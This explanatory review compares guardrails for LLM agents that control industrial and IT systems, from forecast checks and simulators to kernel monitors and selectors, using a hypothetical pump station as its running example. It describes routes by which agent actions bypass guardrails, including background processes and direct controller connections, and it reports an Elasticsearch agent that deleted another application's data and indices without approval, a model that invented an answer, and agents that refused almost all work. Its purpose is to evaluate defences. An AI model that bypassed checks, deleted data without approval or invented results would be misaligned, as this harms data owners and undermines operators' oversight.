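Step 4 is the hardest because an ordinary forecasting model learns from past records, and in those records the operators may have slowed the pump mainly when the bearing was already hot. The model may then associate low speed with high temperature and predict that slowing the pump will make the bearing hotter. To avoid this, the system needs either a physical model of the pump or data from deliberate changes of speed.

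*Large Language Models for Control* (2025) compares LLMs that choose control actions from a prompt alone with versions that can also use past data or have other models score the candidate actions. Prompting alone gave workable control. The versions with these tools adapted better to new objectives but could be more sensitive to constraints.

### A water tank in Neuro-Agentic Control

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) applies all five steps to data from SWaT, an experimental water treatment plant used in security research. TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on a large collection of time series, predicts the level of one tank for the next 24 time steps. If the predicted peak reaches 1,000 mm, the plant's critical level, the LLM Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. Code discards any proposal that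 would add water, drain more than 60 mm per step, or last fewer than 5 or more than 50 steps.

The system does not run TimesFM again for each proposal. Code adjusts the original forecast instead. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted level at step $t$, $\mu$ the drain rate (a negative number) and $\delta$ the duration, the adjusted level is

$$\hat{y}'_t = \hat{y}_t + \mu \cdot \min(t, \delta).$$

The level falls by the same amount at every step while the valve is open, and the whole reduction remains after the valve closes. A proposal's score is its highest adjusted level, and the proposal with the lowest score is chosen. The table shows the calculation for two proposals, using an invented forecast that stays at 1,080 mm after the sixth step.

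| Step | Forecast without action | Drain 40 mm per step for 5 steps | Drain 15 mm per step for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030 | 990 | 1,015 |
| 2 | 1,050 | 970 | 1,020 |
| 3 | 1,070 | 950 | 1,025 |
| 4 | 1,080 | 920 | 1,020 |
| 5 | 1,080 | 880 | 1,005 |
| 6 | 1,080 | 880 | 990 |
| Peak | 1,080 | 990 | 1,025 |

Both proposals beat doing nothing, and the system chooses the first because 990 is the lower peak.

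Under the formula, any drain lowers every value in the forecast, so every proposal that passes the fixed limits also beats doing nothing. The forecast can therefore rank the permitted drains, but it can never reject all of them.

The score also doesn't penalise draining too much. In the example, draining 60 mm per step gives a peak of 970 mm whether the drain lasts 5 steps or 50, because the peak comes at the first step. The 5-step drain leaves 780 mm in the tank, within the plant's normal range of 500 to 800 mm, while the 50-step drain empties the tank after 18 steps. Both drains get the same score, so the algorithm keeps whichever the LLM listed first.

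### Fifteen trials and three forecasters

Gopali and colleagues ran 15 trials, altering the recent tank readings in each to imitate an attack. Five trials had a sudden rise of 150 mm, five had a slow drift of 100 mm, and five had random noise around a rise of 80 mm. They repeated the trials with a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a temporal convolutional network (TCN) in place of TimesFM. Both networks were smaller than TimesFM and were trained on the plant's data.

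By their count, the system prevented 5 breaches in 15 trials with TimesFM, 4 with the LSTM and 2 with the TCN. But many of the 15 trials had no predicted breach to prevent. The ranking changes if only the trials with a forecast above 1,000 mm count:

| Forecaster | Trials with a forecast above 1,000 mm | Adjusted forecast below 1,000 mm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 | 100% |
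| TCN | 6 | 2 | 33% |

This doesn't make the LSTM the best forecaster. In trial 13, TimesFM predicted a peak of 1,072 mm, the TCN 993 mm and the LSTM 968 mm. Either the LSTM missed a real overflow or TimesFM raised a false alarm, and there is no way to tell which because the trials involve no plant and no independent simulator. The trials score each forecaster on its own forecast minus the fixed adjustment, so a "prevented breach" means only that the subtraction brought the prediction below 1,000 mm.

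Gopali and colleagues also report that TimesFM reduced the risk most, by an average of 48.5 mm, compared with 16.8 mm for the LSTM and 20.3 mm for the TCN. This measure depends heavily on when the forecast peaks. Draining 50 mm per step lowers a peak at the first step by 50 mm and a peak at the fifth by 250 mm. A model that predicts a late peak can therefore show a large "risk reduction" even if the prediction is wrong.

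Some of the drains may have been unnecessary. Gopali and colleagues describe the slow drift as sensor bias and the noise as sensor corruption, neither of which would change the actual water level. Two of TimesFM's five prevented breaches came from trials with these faults. If the sensor reads 100 mm too high, a check based on a good forecast of its readings will still recommend draining a tank that is not too full. The forecast check therefore depends on input validation, as a business rule does.

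The method is limited by what the LLM proposes. In trial 4, TimesFM predicted a peak of 1,105 mm, and the system chose a "Controlled Slow Drain" that lowered it by only 29 mm. A drain always lowers the peak by at least one step's worth, so this one ran at 29 mm per step or less. The limits allow 60 mm per step, which would have scored better, so the LLM must either not have proposed a faster drain or have proposed one that broke another limit.

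### Whether the system blocked hallucinated actions

Gopali and colleagues claim that the system executed no hallucinated action. They count a proposal as hallucinated if it would add water, exceeds the limits, has the wrong format or makes the forecast worse. Code rejects all of these before execution, so the result follows from the design, as did the zero violations in the Carnegie Mellon experiment. It would be useful to measure how often the LLM made such proposals and what stopped them.

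The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the system blocked bad proposals. The discussion says that the LLM proposed actions in the wrong direction, and that the system simulated them with TimesFM, blocked them, and then only monitored the tank until the LLM proposed a valid drain. But the results table marks "hallucination rejected" as false in all 15 trials. The text calls the same column "Hallucinated Action Executed", in which case false would mean that no hallucinated action was carried out. The table also shows the system only monitoring the tank in trials where the forecast stayed below 1,000 mm, and the LLM proposed nothing in those trials.

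The number of rejections doesn't show how many of the LLM's proposals were bad. In each of the eight active trials, the LLM made three proposals and the system chose one, so it would have rejected 16 of the 24 even if all of them had been sensible. Gopali and colleagues say that some of the 16 were hallucinated, but not how many.

In the algorithm, the rule against adding water comes before the forecast adjustment, so the forecast shouldn't have been involved. The experiment supports the claim that a one-line test of the sign can stop a drain command that would fill the tank. It doesn't show that TimesFM stopped anything the rules would have let through.

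Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the linear adjustment leaves out changing inflow, hydraulic effects and sensor delay, and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator. The full cycle takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough for a tank.

### Testing actions in a plant simulator

In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), an LLM proposes a way to recover from a fault, and a simulator tests the proposal on a model of the plant with that fault present. Code then checks whether the plant reaches an acceptable state without breaking its limits. If not, the LLM receives the reason and tries again. If no proposal passes in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

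This simulation can reject a permitted action because the action's effect depends on the state of the plant. In one fault, for example, the cooling valve of a chemical reactor was stuck almost closed, so the reactor might be unable to reach a new temperature target even if the target was within limits. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable set of targets in all ten runs, after about two retries on average. GPT-4o-mini did so in four runs and used up its retries in the other six.

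Across three reactor faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Runs that ended with the safety system in control counted as failures, even if the reactor kept working. In a second plant, which mixes liquids from several tanks, the two models succeeded in 50 and 41 of 50 runs with a fault. (The paper's totals of 60 and 51 out of 60 seem to include ten runs without one.)

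The experiment had no runs without the simulation step, so it doesn't show how many bad actions that step stopped. The plants were simulated too, and Vyas and colleagues assume that the model used for vetting represents the plant well. They also point out that the simulator can only test actions against faults that somebody has modelled. At the pump station, a simulator that models worn bearings but not blocked inlets might allow a higher speed for a pump that is running dry.

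### When an LLM predicts the consequences

Many actions, such as sending an email or changing a customer record, have no simulator, so some systems vet them by asking an LLM to predict their effects. A model that predicts how actions will change their surroundings is called a *world model*. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that uses a world model to vet the actions of agents that operate computers. The guardrail made the agents safer with world models of several sizes, but the paper concludes from an analysis of its failures that its effectiveness is limited by the quality of its reasoning and its safety policy.

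Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the idea more broadly. Four LLMs acted as agents in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office work with limits on which tools and data an agent may use. IS-Bench contains household tasks with physical hazards, such as pouring water near a power strip. Each agent worked in three ways:

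- **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own judgment.
- **Optional prediction.** The agent may ask the world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
- **Prediction as a gate.** The world model assesses each eligible action. If it predicts too much risk, the software blocks the action, and the agent must propose another, which goes through the same check.

In the main experiment, the same LLM was both the agent and the world model. Each table cell lists the results without prediction, with optional prediction, and with the gate, in that order.

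| Agent | Office work: safety score | Office work: completion score | Household: tasks completed | Household: completed and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6% | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6% | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2% | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2% |
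| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0% | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0% |

In office work, the gate raised all four agents' safety scores, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 points for GPT, and by little or nothing for the other two. Optional predictions had no consistent effect. In the household tasks, the gate raised the share of safe successes only for Gemini.

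The results are reported without margins of error, but two details suggest how much they vary by chance. The office experiments include three results for Qwen without predictions, with safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so a difference of two points could easily be chance. In the household tasks, GPT's safe successes fell from 27.5 to 22.0 percent when it was offered an optional prediction tool, but it never used the tool, so the predictions can't have caused the fall. Either the offer itself changed GPT's behaviour, or household results vary by about five points from run to run. If they do vary that much, only Gemini's gain and GLM's loss under the gate are large enough to take seriously.

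The result might have been due to each LLM checking its own work, so Zhao and colleagues also paired Qwen with other world models. With Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the predictor, optional predictions lowered Qwen's safety score in office work by about 5 to 6 points, and the gate raised it by about 3 to 4. Both effects were in the same direction as before, but the gate helped less.

The gate raised the average number of tokens per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 in office work (6.3 times as many) and from 45,000 to 141,000 in household tasks (3.2 times as many). *DreamGuard* (2026) describes the same problem with guardrails that use an LLM to look ahead.

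### Accuracy further ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately on recorded runs. They gave seven LLMs the history up to some point and the next proposed action, and asked them to predict whether a particular action in the sequence would be risky. That action ranged from the proposed action itself to the sixth action in office work and the third in household tasks.

Several models detected far fewer of the risky actions beyond the first horizon and correctly named the broken rule less often. Their overall accuracy often stayed fairly stable and hid these misses, because most actions were harmless.

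The decline was uneven. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict the results of agents' actions, detected a fairly steady share of the risks in office work, and some household results recovered at the third horizon. Access to the task's full rules could also help the models find risks.

These tests require more than forecasting consequences, though. To judge the sixth action, the model must also guess the five actions that follow the proposed one. Forecasting a pump's behavior is easier than this if the pump keeps a constant speed for the next hour. The task becomes similar to these tests if the orchestrator may issue five more commands in that time.

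### Whether agents use the predictions

In office work, agents that could request a prediction did so in 25 to 47 percent of runs. They then changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but at most 20 percent of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

To find out what the gate's benefit depends on, Zhao and colleagues changed the predictions. In one version they reversed them, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. In another, they ran each proposed action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment, and reported the actual result. The table gives safety and completion scores for office work.

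| Source of the feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversed predictions produced the highest safety scores because the agents finished hardly any work, and an agent that does nothing breaks no rule about tools or data. The same score would be misleading at a pump station, where an orchestrator that never acts would break no rule on actions but would let the bearing burn out.

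Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist even when the predictions are corrupted. In their clearest example, replacing the explanation with unrelated text raised Qwen's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered its completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. This version kept the verdict on whether the action was risky, which is the gate's most important input, so the result shows only that Qwen didn't need the explanation to score well on safety, not that the prediction was irrelevant. For Gemini, removing or garbling the explanation lowered both scores.

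The sandbox removes prediction errors for the next step. Compared with ordinary predictions, it raised Gemini's safety score by about 10 points but didn't improve Qwen's or GLM's. Seeing the correct result of one action doesn't stop the agent from choosing a bad action later.

In one household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and its feedback was to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's assessment still mentioned the live strip but estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed the safety check. A fixed rule against pouring beside a live strip would have blocked both attempts. If the pump station's operator adds a forecast to its rules, the forecast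 should therefore be able to block more actions but never override a rule that forbids one.

### Settling conflicts without a forecast

A system can also use fixed priorities to choose between competing actions. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, did this for the ventilation of a simulated dairy barn. Each control loop has its own LLM agent, which manages one measured quantity and is given its target and priority. A separate orchestrator resolves conflicts between the agents. In one version the orchestrator is ordinary code, and in the other it is an LLM from the Claude family that runs at a slower pace.

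The code relies on *selectors*, which have long been standard in process control. Suppose one agent requests a fan speed of 70 percent to cool the barn, and another requests 40 percent to remove moisture. A MAX selector takes the higher value, 70, which satisfies both. If a third agent allows at most 55 percent to protect the animals from draughts, a MIN selector placed after the first one reduces the speed to 55. The order of the selectors determines which need has priority, and an LLM cannot change that order by arguing.

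Nogueira and Skogestad ran the system over four simulated days with weather from different seasons. The agents used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small LLM that ran offline on a consumer graphics card, and made a decision every five minutes. Each decision came with a written reason that an operator could keep in a logbook.

The paper states that the orchestrator resolves every conflict deterministically, whatever the LLMs produce. This follows from the design of the rule-based version, and a four-day test in one simulated barn adds little evidence for it. An LLM orchestrator would need the same code to make the final choice for its decisions to be deterministic too.

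The selector is guaranteed only to pick correctly among the values it receives, and those values come from the LLMs. If the cooling agent wrongly requests 10 percent on a hot day and the moisture agent requests 20, the MAX selector chooses 20 and the barn overheats. The fan therefore needs a minimum speed for hot weather, set in code, just as the pump needs a thermal switch that works without the orchestrator.

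## Reports from working systems

In most experiments so far, researchers designed the test so that every action passed through the guardrail. In a working system, the LLM may be able to bypass it.

### Which actions reach a guardrail

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured this gap for LLM agents that can run programs and use a network. They listed 15 ways an LLM's decision can take effect. One is an ordinary tool call over HTTP. An agent may also write a file directly, open its own network connection, start a background process that keeps running after the tool call ends, or schedule a task to run later.

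They then worked out which paths a guardrail can check from each position in the system:

| Position of the guardrail | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | Content of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers | 3 | Content of each request |
| Inside the program that runs the LLM | 5 | Tool arguments, and in some designs the tool's name |
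| Kernel (the core of the operating system) | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

The kernel handles nearly every action but has no record of which tool call caused it. Five paths, including background processes and scheduled tasks, bypass every position outside the kernel. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified operate at the positions with narrower coverage.

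The group tested the analysis on eight arrangements of guardrails:

1. The software confirms that the guardrail blocks a forbidden test action.
2. It replays the same 15 actions without an LLM, so that every run is identical.
3. It records the guardrail's decisions and, separately, what the kernel observes.
4. It compares the two records. If an action took effect and the guardrail has no decision on it, the action bypassed the guardrail.

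A gateway combined with checks inside the agent program covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a guardrail in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls, because it monitors only some of the events visible from the kernel. Together the two would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though the group did not test that combination.

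The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the table's entries for the other 11 come from analysis. "Checked" means that the guardrail received the action, but it may still have made the wrong decision.

At the pump station, an orchestrator that can run Python could write a script that sends a stop command straight to the pump's controller, bypassing both the standby rule and the cooldown. The simplest remedy is a network block that lets only the guardrail software reach the controller. In the guardscope tests, such a block stopped both direct connections that the gateway could not check.

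### A closed list of security actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos et al., 2026) describes a system that responds to computer security alerts. The LLM reads an incident, picks from six types of action, such as blocking a network address or disabling an account, and names the target. Ordinary code writes the command. Code also checks that the action is on the list, the target has the right format, and the finished command uses only permitted programs. A cooldown limits how often the same alert rule can trigger action on the same target.

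A second guardrail uses NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for placing checks around an LLM. It makes extra LLM calls to screen the main LLM's inputs and outputs. The group tested it on 200 inputs designed to manipulate the LLM and 1,000 harmless log lines. They also tried running two checks that need less compute before it.

| Set-up | Manipulative inputs detected | False positives | LLM calls per request | Median time |
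|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 25.0% | 0% | 1 | 0.31 s |
| Full guardrail | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3 | 14.14 s |
| Fixed patterns, then full guardrail | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small LLM decides what to screen | 58.0% | 0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |

The 0.1 percent rate comes from a single blocked line, so the true rate could be nearly 0.5 percent. The fixed patterns caught every input in their test, but the test used only the kinds of input they were written for, so this is little evidence of how they would handle other kinds. The small LLM saved time by letting most requests, including many manipulative ones, skip the full guardrail.

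Harmless requests take longest because they need three LLM calls in a row: one to check the input, one to answer and one to check the output. Koutidis and colleagues consider this too slow for a live control loop and recommend that a person approve each action or that the system act with a delay. The test ran on a single Apple computer, and faster hardware would shorten the wait. At the pump station, a 14-second wait would hardly matter for an inspection order, but it could matter if a bearing were seizing.

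The group also simulated three kinds of incident, and the LLM proposed 41 actions in response. Thirty-six had the right type and target. One had the wrong target, in a format that the code would have rejected. The other four were to block a network address when the right response was to disable an account.

Koutidis and colleagues count both kinds of mistake as contained, but the code would have stopped only the first. Blocking a valid address is an action on the list and passes every check, just as a shutdown command for the wrong pump can. The system ran in manual mode and executed none of the 41 actions, so the trial did not test the whole path from proposal to execution.

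### Advice for maintenance teams

IBM's Condition Insight uses an LLM to explain each machine's condition and recommend maintenance. It only gives advice, so it avoids the risk of taking a wrong action itself. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an early-access release in maintenance software and an evaluation on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites.

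Ordinary code summarises the meter readings before the LLM receives them. For a counter of running hours, it calculates the increase since the last reading. A decrease means the counter was reset, and a long period without any increase may mean the machine stood still or the meter failed. For temperature or pressure, the code flags values far from the machine's own average.

The system also has a kind of agreement check. The LLM classifies each machine as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and fixed rules do the same. With a general prompt, the two agreed on about 70 percent of machines. When the prompt included the criteria behind the rules, they agreed on about 90 percent. (The paper gives both 0.89 and 0.91 for the version with all the data.)

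This increase shows that the LLM follows the criteria better once it has them, but the classifications could still be wrong, because any mistake in the criteria now affects both the LLM and the rules. Comparing the classifications with later breakdowns would be a better test. Even at 90 percent agreement, someone would have to resolve disagreements about roughly 150 of 1,500 machines.

O'Donncha and colleagues write that the checks revised or suppressed unsupported conclusions, but they don't report how many, or how many of those conclusions were correct. They estimate that the system reduces the work on one machine from 20–30 minutes to 15–30 seconds. The first figure comes from discussions with practitioners, and the second leaves out the time a person needs to review the advice.

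*Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management*, by Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, describes a second IBM system, an agent that can propose work orders. It is in daily use at a data centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, and is now part of IBM's Maximo software. The LLM writes and runs Python code to analyse alerts and past repairs. Its inputs are typed records, so code can reject a date or equipment number in the wrong form. Staff review each recommended work order in the maintenance system.

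The group tested the agent on 36 typical requests. It completed 72 percent with the LLM Granite and 56 percent with Mistral-Large, before reviewing any failed attempts and trying again. Most failures, such as faulty code or endless loops, were easy to notice.

A made-up result is harder to notice. A type check would not catch an invented failure probability of 0.30, for example, because the value is a valid number. In a smaller test, the group removed the ready-made analysis functions and asked Mistral-Large to predict upcoming work orders. The model failed at first, then invented an answer when given more detailed instructions.

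Site engineers reported 25 to 40 percent faster diagnoses and fewer unplanned outages. The paper does not explain how they measured this. It also reports that the people involved asked for long-term validation and comparisons with simpler systems.

### Particle accelerators and X-ray instruments

Scientific facilities have more experience letting an LLM operate hardware. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software used in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. The LLM writes a complete plan before anything runs, and an operator can edit or reject it. Every step that changes the machine needs approval, and the software enforces operating limits.

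A summary of the journal version of *Osprey* gives more detail on those limits. The software scans the code the LLM has written for commands that would change the machine, and compares their values with a database of permitted ranges. The pump station's speed limits work similarly, but here the check must first find the commands inside a program. A scan could miss a command that the program assembles only as it runs, so the limits should apply again when the command reaches the hardware.

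In the main example, a user wanted to know whether moving a set of magnets changes the size of the electron beam. The LLM looked up the range the magnets had moved over in the previous three days and wrote a script that took them through 30 positions in that range and back. At each position, the script waited five seconds for the magnets to settle and then measured the beam five times. The range was a sensible choice because the machine had already operated safely within it.

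The user requested the five-second wait, and the LLM wrote it into the script. It serves the same purpose as the pump station's 25-minute cooldown between speed changes, but it works only if the LLM writes the script correctly.

Hellert and colleagues say the procedure runs without operator steering, but they also require approval for every control step. Presumably the operator approves the script and it then runs by itself. One approval would then cover about 60 movements, and the operator would have to read code to know what those movements are.

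*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system cut preparation time for a typical task by two orders of magnitude, even compared with an expert, and upheld all safety constraints. This is good evidence that the approach can work on a real accelerator. But neither paper reports how many plans operators rejected or how many sound commands the limits blocked.

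*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes software at the Advanced Photon Source, near Chicago, through which LLM agents operate X-ray instruments. Commands that change an instrument go to a server that can run only one operation at a time, so the server rejects them if a measurement is in progress. Agents can still read sensors during a measurement, because readings don't require the server to be free.

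This check doesn't depend on the LLM's judgment, but it covers only commands that go through the server. Du and colleagues point out that it cannot detect a person moving a motor by hand or a second program controlling the same device. It also doesn't impose a cooldown, so an agent can send a new command as soon as the measurement ends. They also recommend limiting the rate of commands, but give no values.

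By design, the server leaves human approval to the program that runs the LLM, so that operators have one consistent place to approve actions. If someone connects a program that has no approval step, the instrument will move without review. At the pump station, the team that writes the orchestrator and the team that runs the controller could each assume that the other asks for approval. The controller could guard against this mistake by refusing any restart request that lacks a valid approval token.

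### An agent that acts alone

*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal — No Human Required* (Mukkolakkal, 2026) describes an agent that repairs a cluster of computers running Elasticsearch, a search database. Ordinary code checks the cluster every 30 seconds. Every five minutes, or immediately after a critical alert, an LLM investigates and can change settings, delete data and restart programs without approval. A blocklist stops certain destructive commands, such as those that erase a whole disk or delete an index (a collection of searchable records) without naming it.

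In the main incident, the cluster had been down for 18 hours. The agent found that the disks were 85 percent full and that another application, Cassandra, had left 347 GB of apparently old data on two machines. It deleted the data, and the cluster's programs could start again. The agent then found 109 indices without a usable copy of their data, and deleted and recreated them. The cluster's status changed from red to green.

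The diagnosis was impressive because the cause lay outside the database. But the deletions show how little the blocklist protects. It let the agent delete another application's files, and the paper describes no check that their owner no longer needed them. A recreated index is empty until someone reloads its records, so a green status doesn't show that the records survived. The records may already have been lost, but a person should have confirmed that before the agent deleted anything. A safer rule would let the agent move old files to other storage and delete them only after their owner agrees.

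Mukkolakkal reports 300 successful runs of the LLM but not the total number of runs or what counted as success. At one run every five minutes, 300 runs take about 25 hours. That is far too short to show that the system meets the paper's target of 99.9999 percent availability, which allows about 31 seconds of downtime a year.

The paper calls this a production deployment, but the cluster is labeled "elasticsearch-benchmark", and the paper lists a separate production cluster for comparison. It also limits each run to 150,000 tokens, but the average run used about 360,000. Either the limit didn't work or the two figures measure different things. An operator should test such limits as carefully as the rules on actions.

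### One practitioner's false blocks

*Five Layers Between Your AI Agent and a Production Outage* (Potluri, 2026) contains one of the few accounts of how a team reduced false blocks. The agent manages cloud services on Amazon's platform. Potluri first used a commercial text filter, tuned to catch every dangerous action, and tested it on 100 requests. The filter had a false positive rate of 40 percent and even blocked requests to list servers.

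The filter also checked only the LLM's text, so the LLM could write that it would scale a service safely and then call a tool that deleted the service. Potluri therefore moved the checks to the tool call and let read-only actions and actions in a test environment skip the text filter. The false positive rate fell to 18 percent, and two further changes reduced it to 1 percent.

These rates appear to be shares of all 100 requests rather than of the harmless ones. In the final test, 40 requests were harmless and 60 dangerous. If the earlier versions used the same mix, the results were as follows:

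| Version | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter alone | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| Low-risk actions skip the filter | 18 of 40 | 3 of 60 |
| Rules also use live data on each resource | 8 of 40 | 3 of 60 |
| Longer list of permitted terms | 1 of 40 | 3 of 60 |

The first version would then have blocked every request, so almost any change would have reduced its false blocks. The improvement from 18 to 1 is more impressive, but Potluri may have tuned the rules on the same requests used to measure the result. New requests would probably produce more errors. The article's introduction also gives 94 percent accuracy and no missed dangerous actions, but its results table gives 96 percent and three misses.

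The final version took an average of 8.1 seconds per request. One layer calls the LLM twice, once with the text filter and once without, and treats a large difference between the answers as a warning. If no one approves a high-risk action within five minutes, the system rejects it. Rejecting by default is reasonable for deleting a server but not for shutting down an overheating pump.

Potluri also set an alarm to go off when the system blocks fewer than 70 percent of requests. It would have gone off in Potluri's own test, where a perfect guardrail would block only 60 percent. In normal operation, most requests should be harmless, so the alarm would sound almost constantly.

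### What the reports leave out

None of these systems has been shown to combine all three layers in a pipeline where an LLM acts on predictions from trained models. The table lists what each report describes.

| System | Setting | Input validation | Agreement check | Rules on actions | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security remediation | Test on one computer | Text screening | None described | Closed list, target format, cooldown | A person |
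| Condition Insight | Early access and evaluation at 14 sites | Meter summaries | LLM against fixed rules | Takes no action | Not applicable |
| Maximo agent | Daily use at one data centre | Typed records | None described | Review of work orders | Maintenance staff |
| Osprey | Accelerator control room | Task and channel lookup | None described | Operating limits | An operator |
| X-ray instrument server | Use at a research facility | Device and plan lookup | None described | No changes during a measurement | Depends on the connected program |
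| Elasticsearch agent | Cluster labelled as a benchmark | Monitoring thresholds | None described | Blocklist | Nobody |
| Potluri's cloud agent | Test of 100 requests | Live data on resources | Two LLM answers | Risk score and policy rules | A person for high-risk actions |

None of the reports from daily use compares similar sites with and without the guardrails. An operator often adds guardrails after a bad year, and the next year might have been better anyway. Even a real improvement may come from another part of the system. For example, the savings from ByteDance's HeteroScale can't be credited to its cooldowns alone.

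Failures can also go unrecorded. If a guardrail lets through a needless pump shutdown, the log lists it as an approved action. If it blocks a necessary restart, a technician may start the pump by hand, and the log won't show that the block was wrong. The teams that built these systems also wrote the reports, and they have little reason to publish trials that went badly.

An operator can learn more about a new rule by first running it in *shadow mode*, where it records its result but doesn't block anything. Engineers then review the actions it would have stopped and count the false blocks. Existing protections need to stay on during the trial. This works well for inspection orders, but a rule that could prevent a wrecked motor should block from the first day.

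The operator could also introduce the guardrails at randomly chosen sites first. With 14 pump stations and one needless shutdown per station each year, the seven stations without guardrails would have about seven shutdowns a year. If the guardrails halved that rate at the other seven, those stations would have three or four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The operator would need several years or many more stations to measure the effect on shutdowns, but could count false blocks within weeks.
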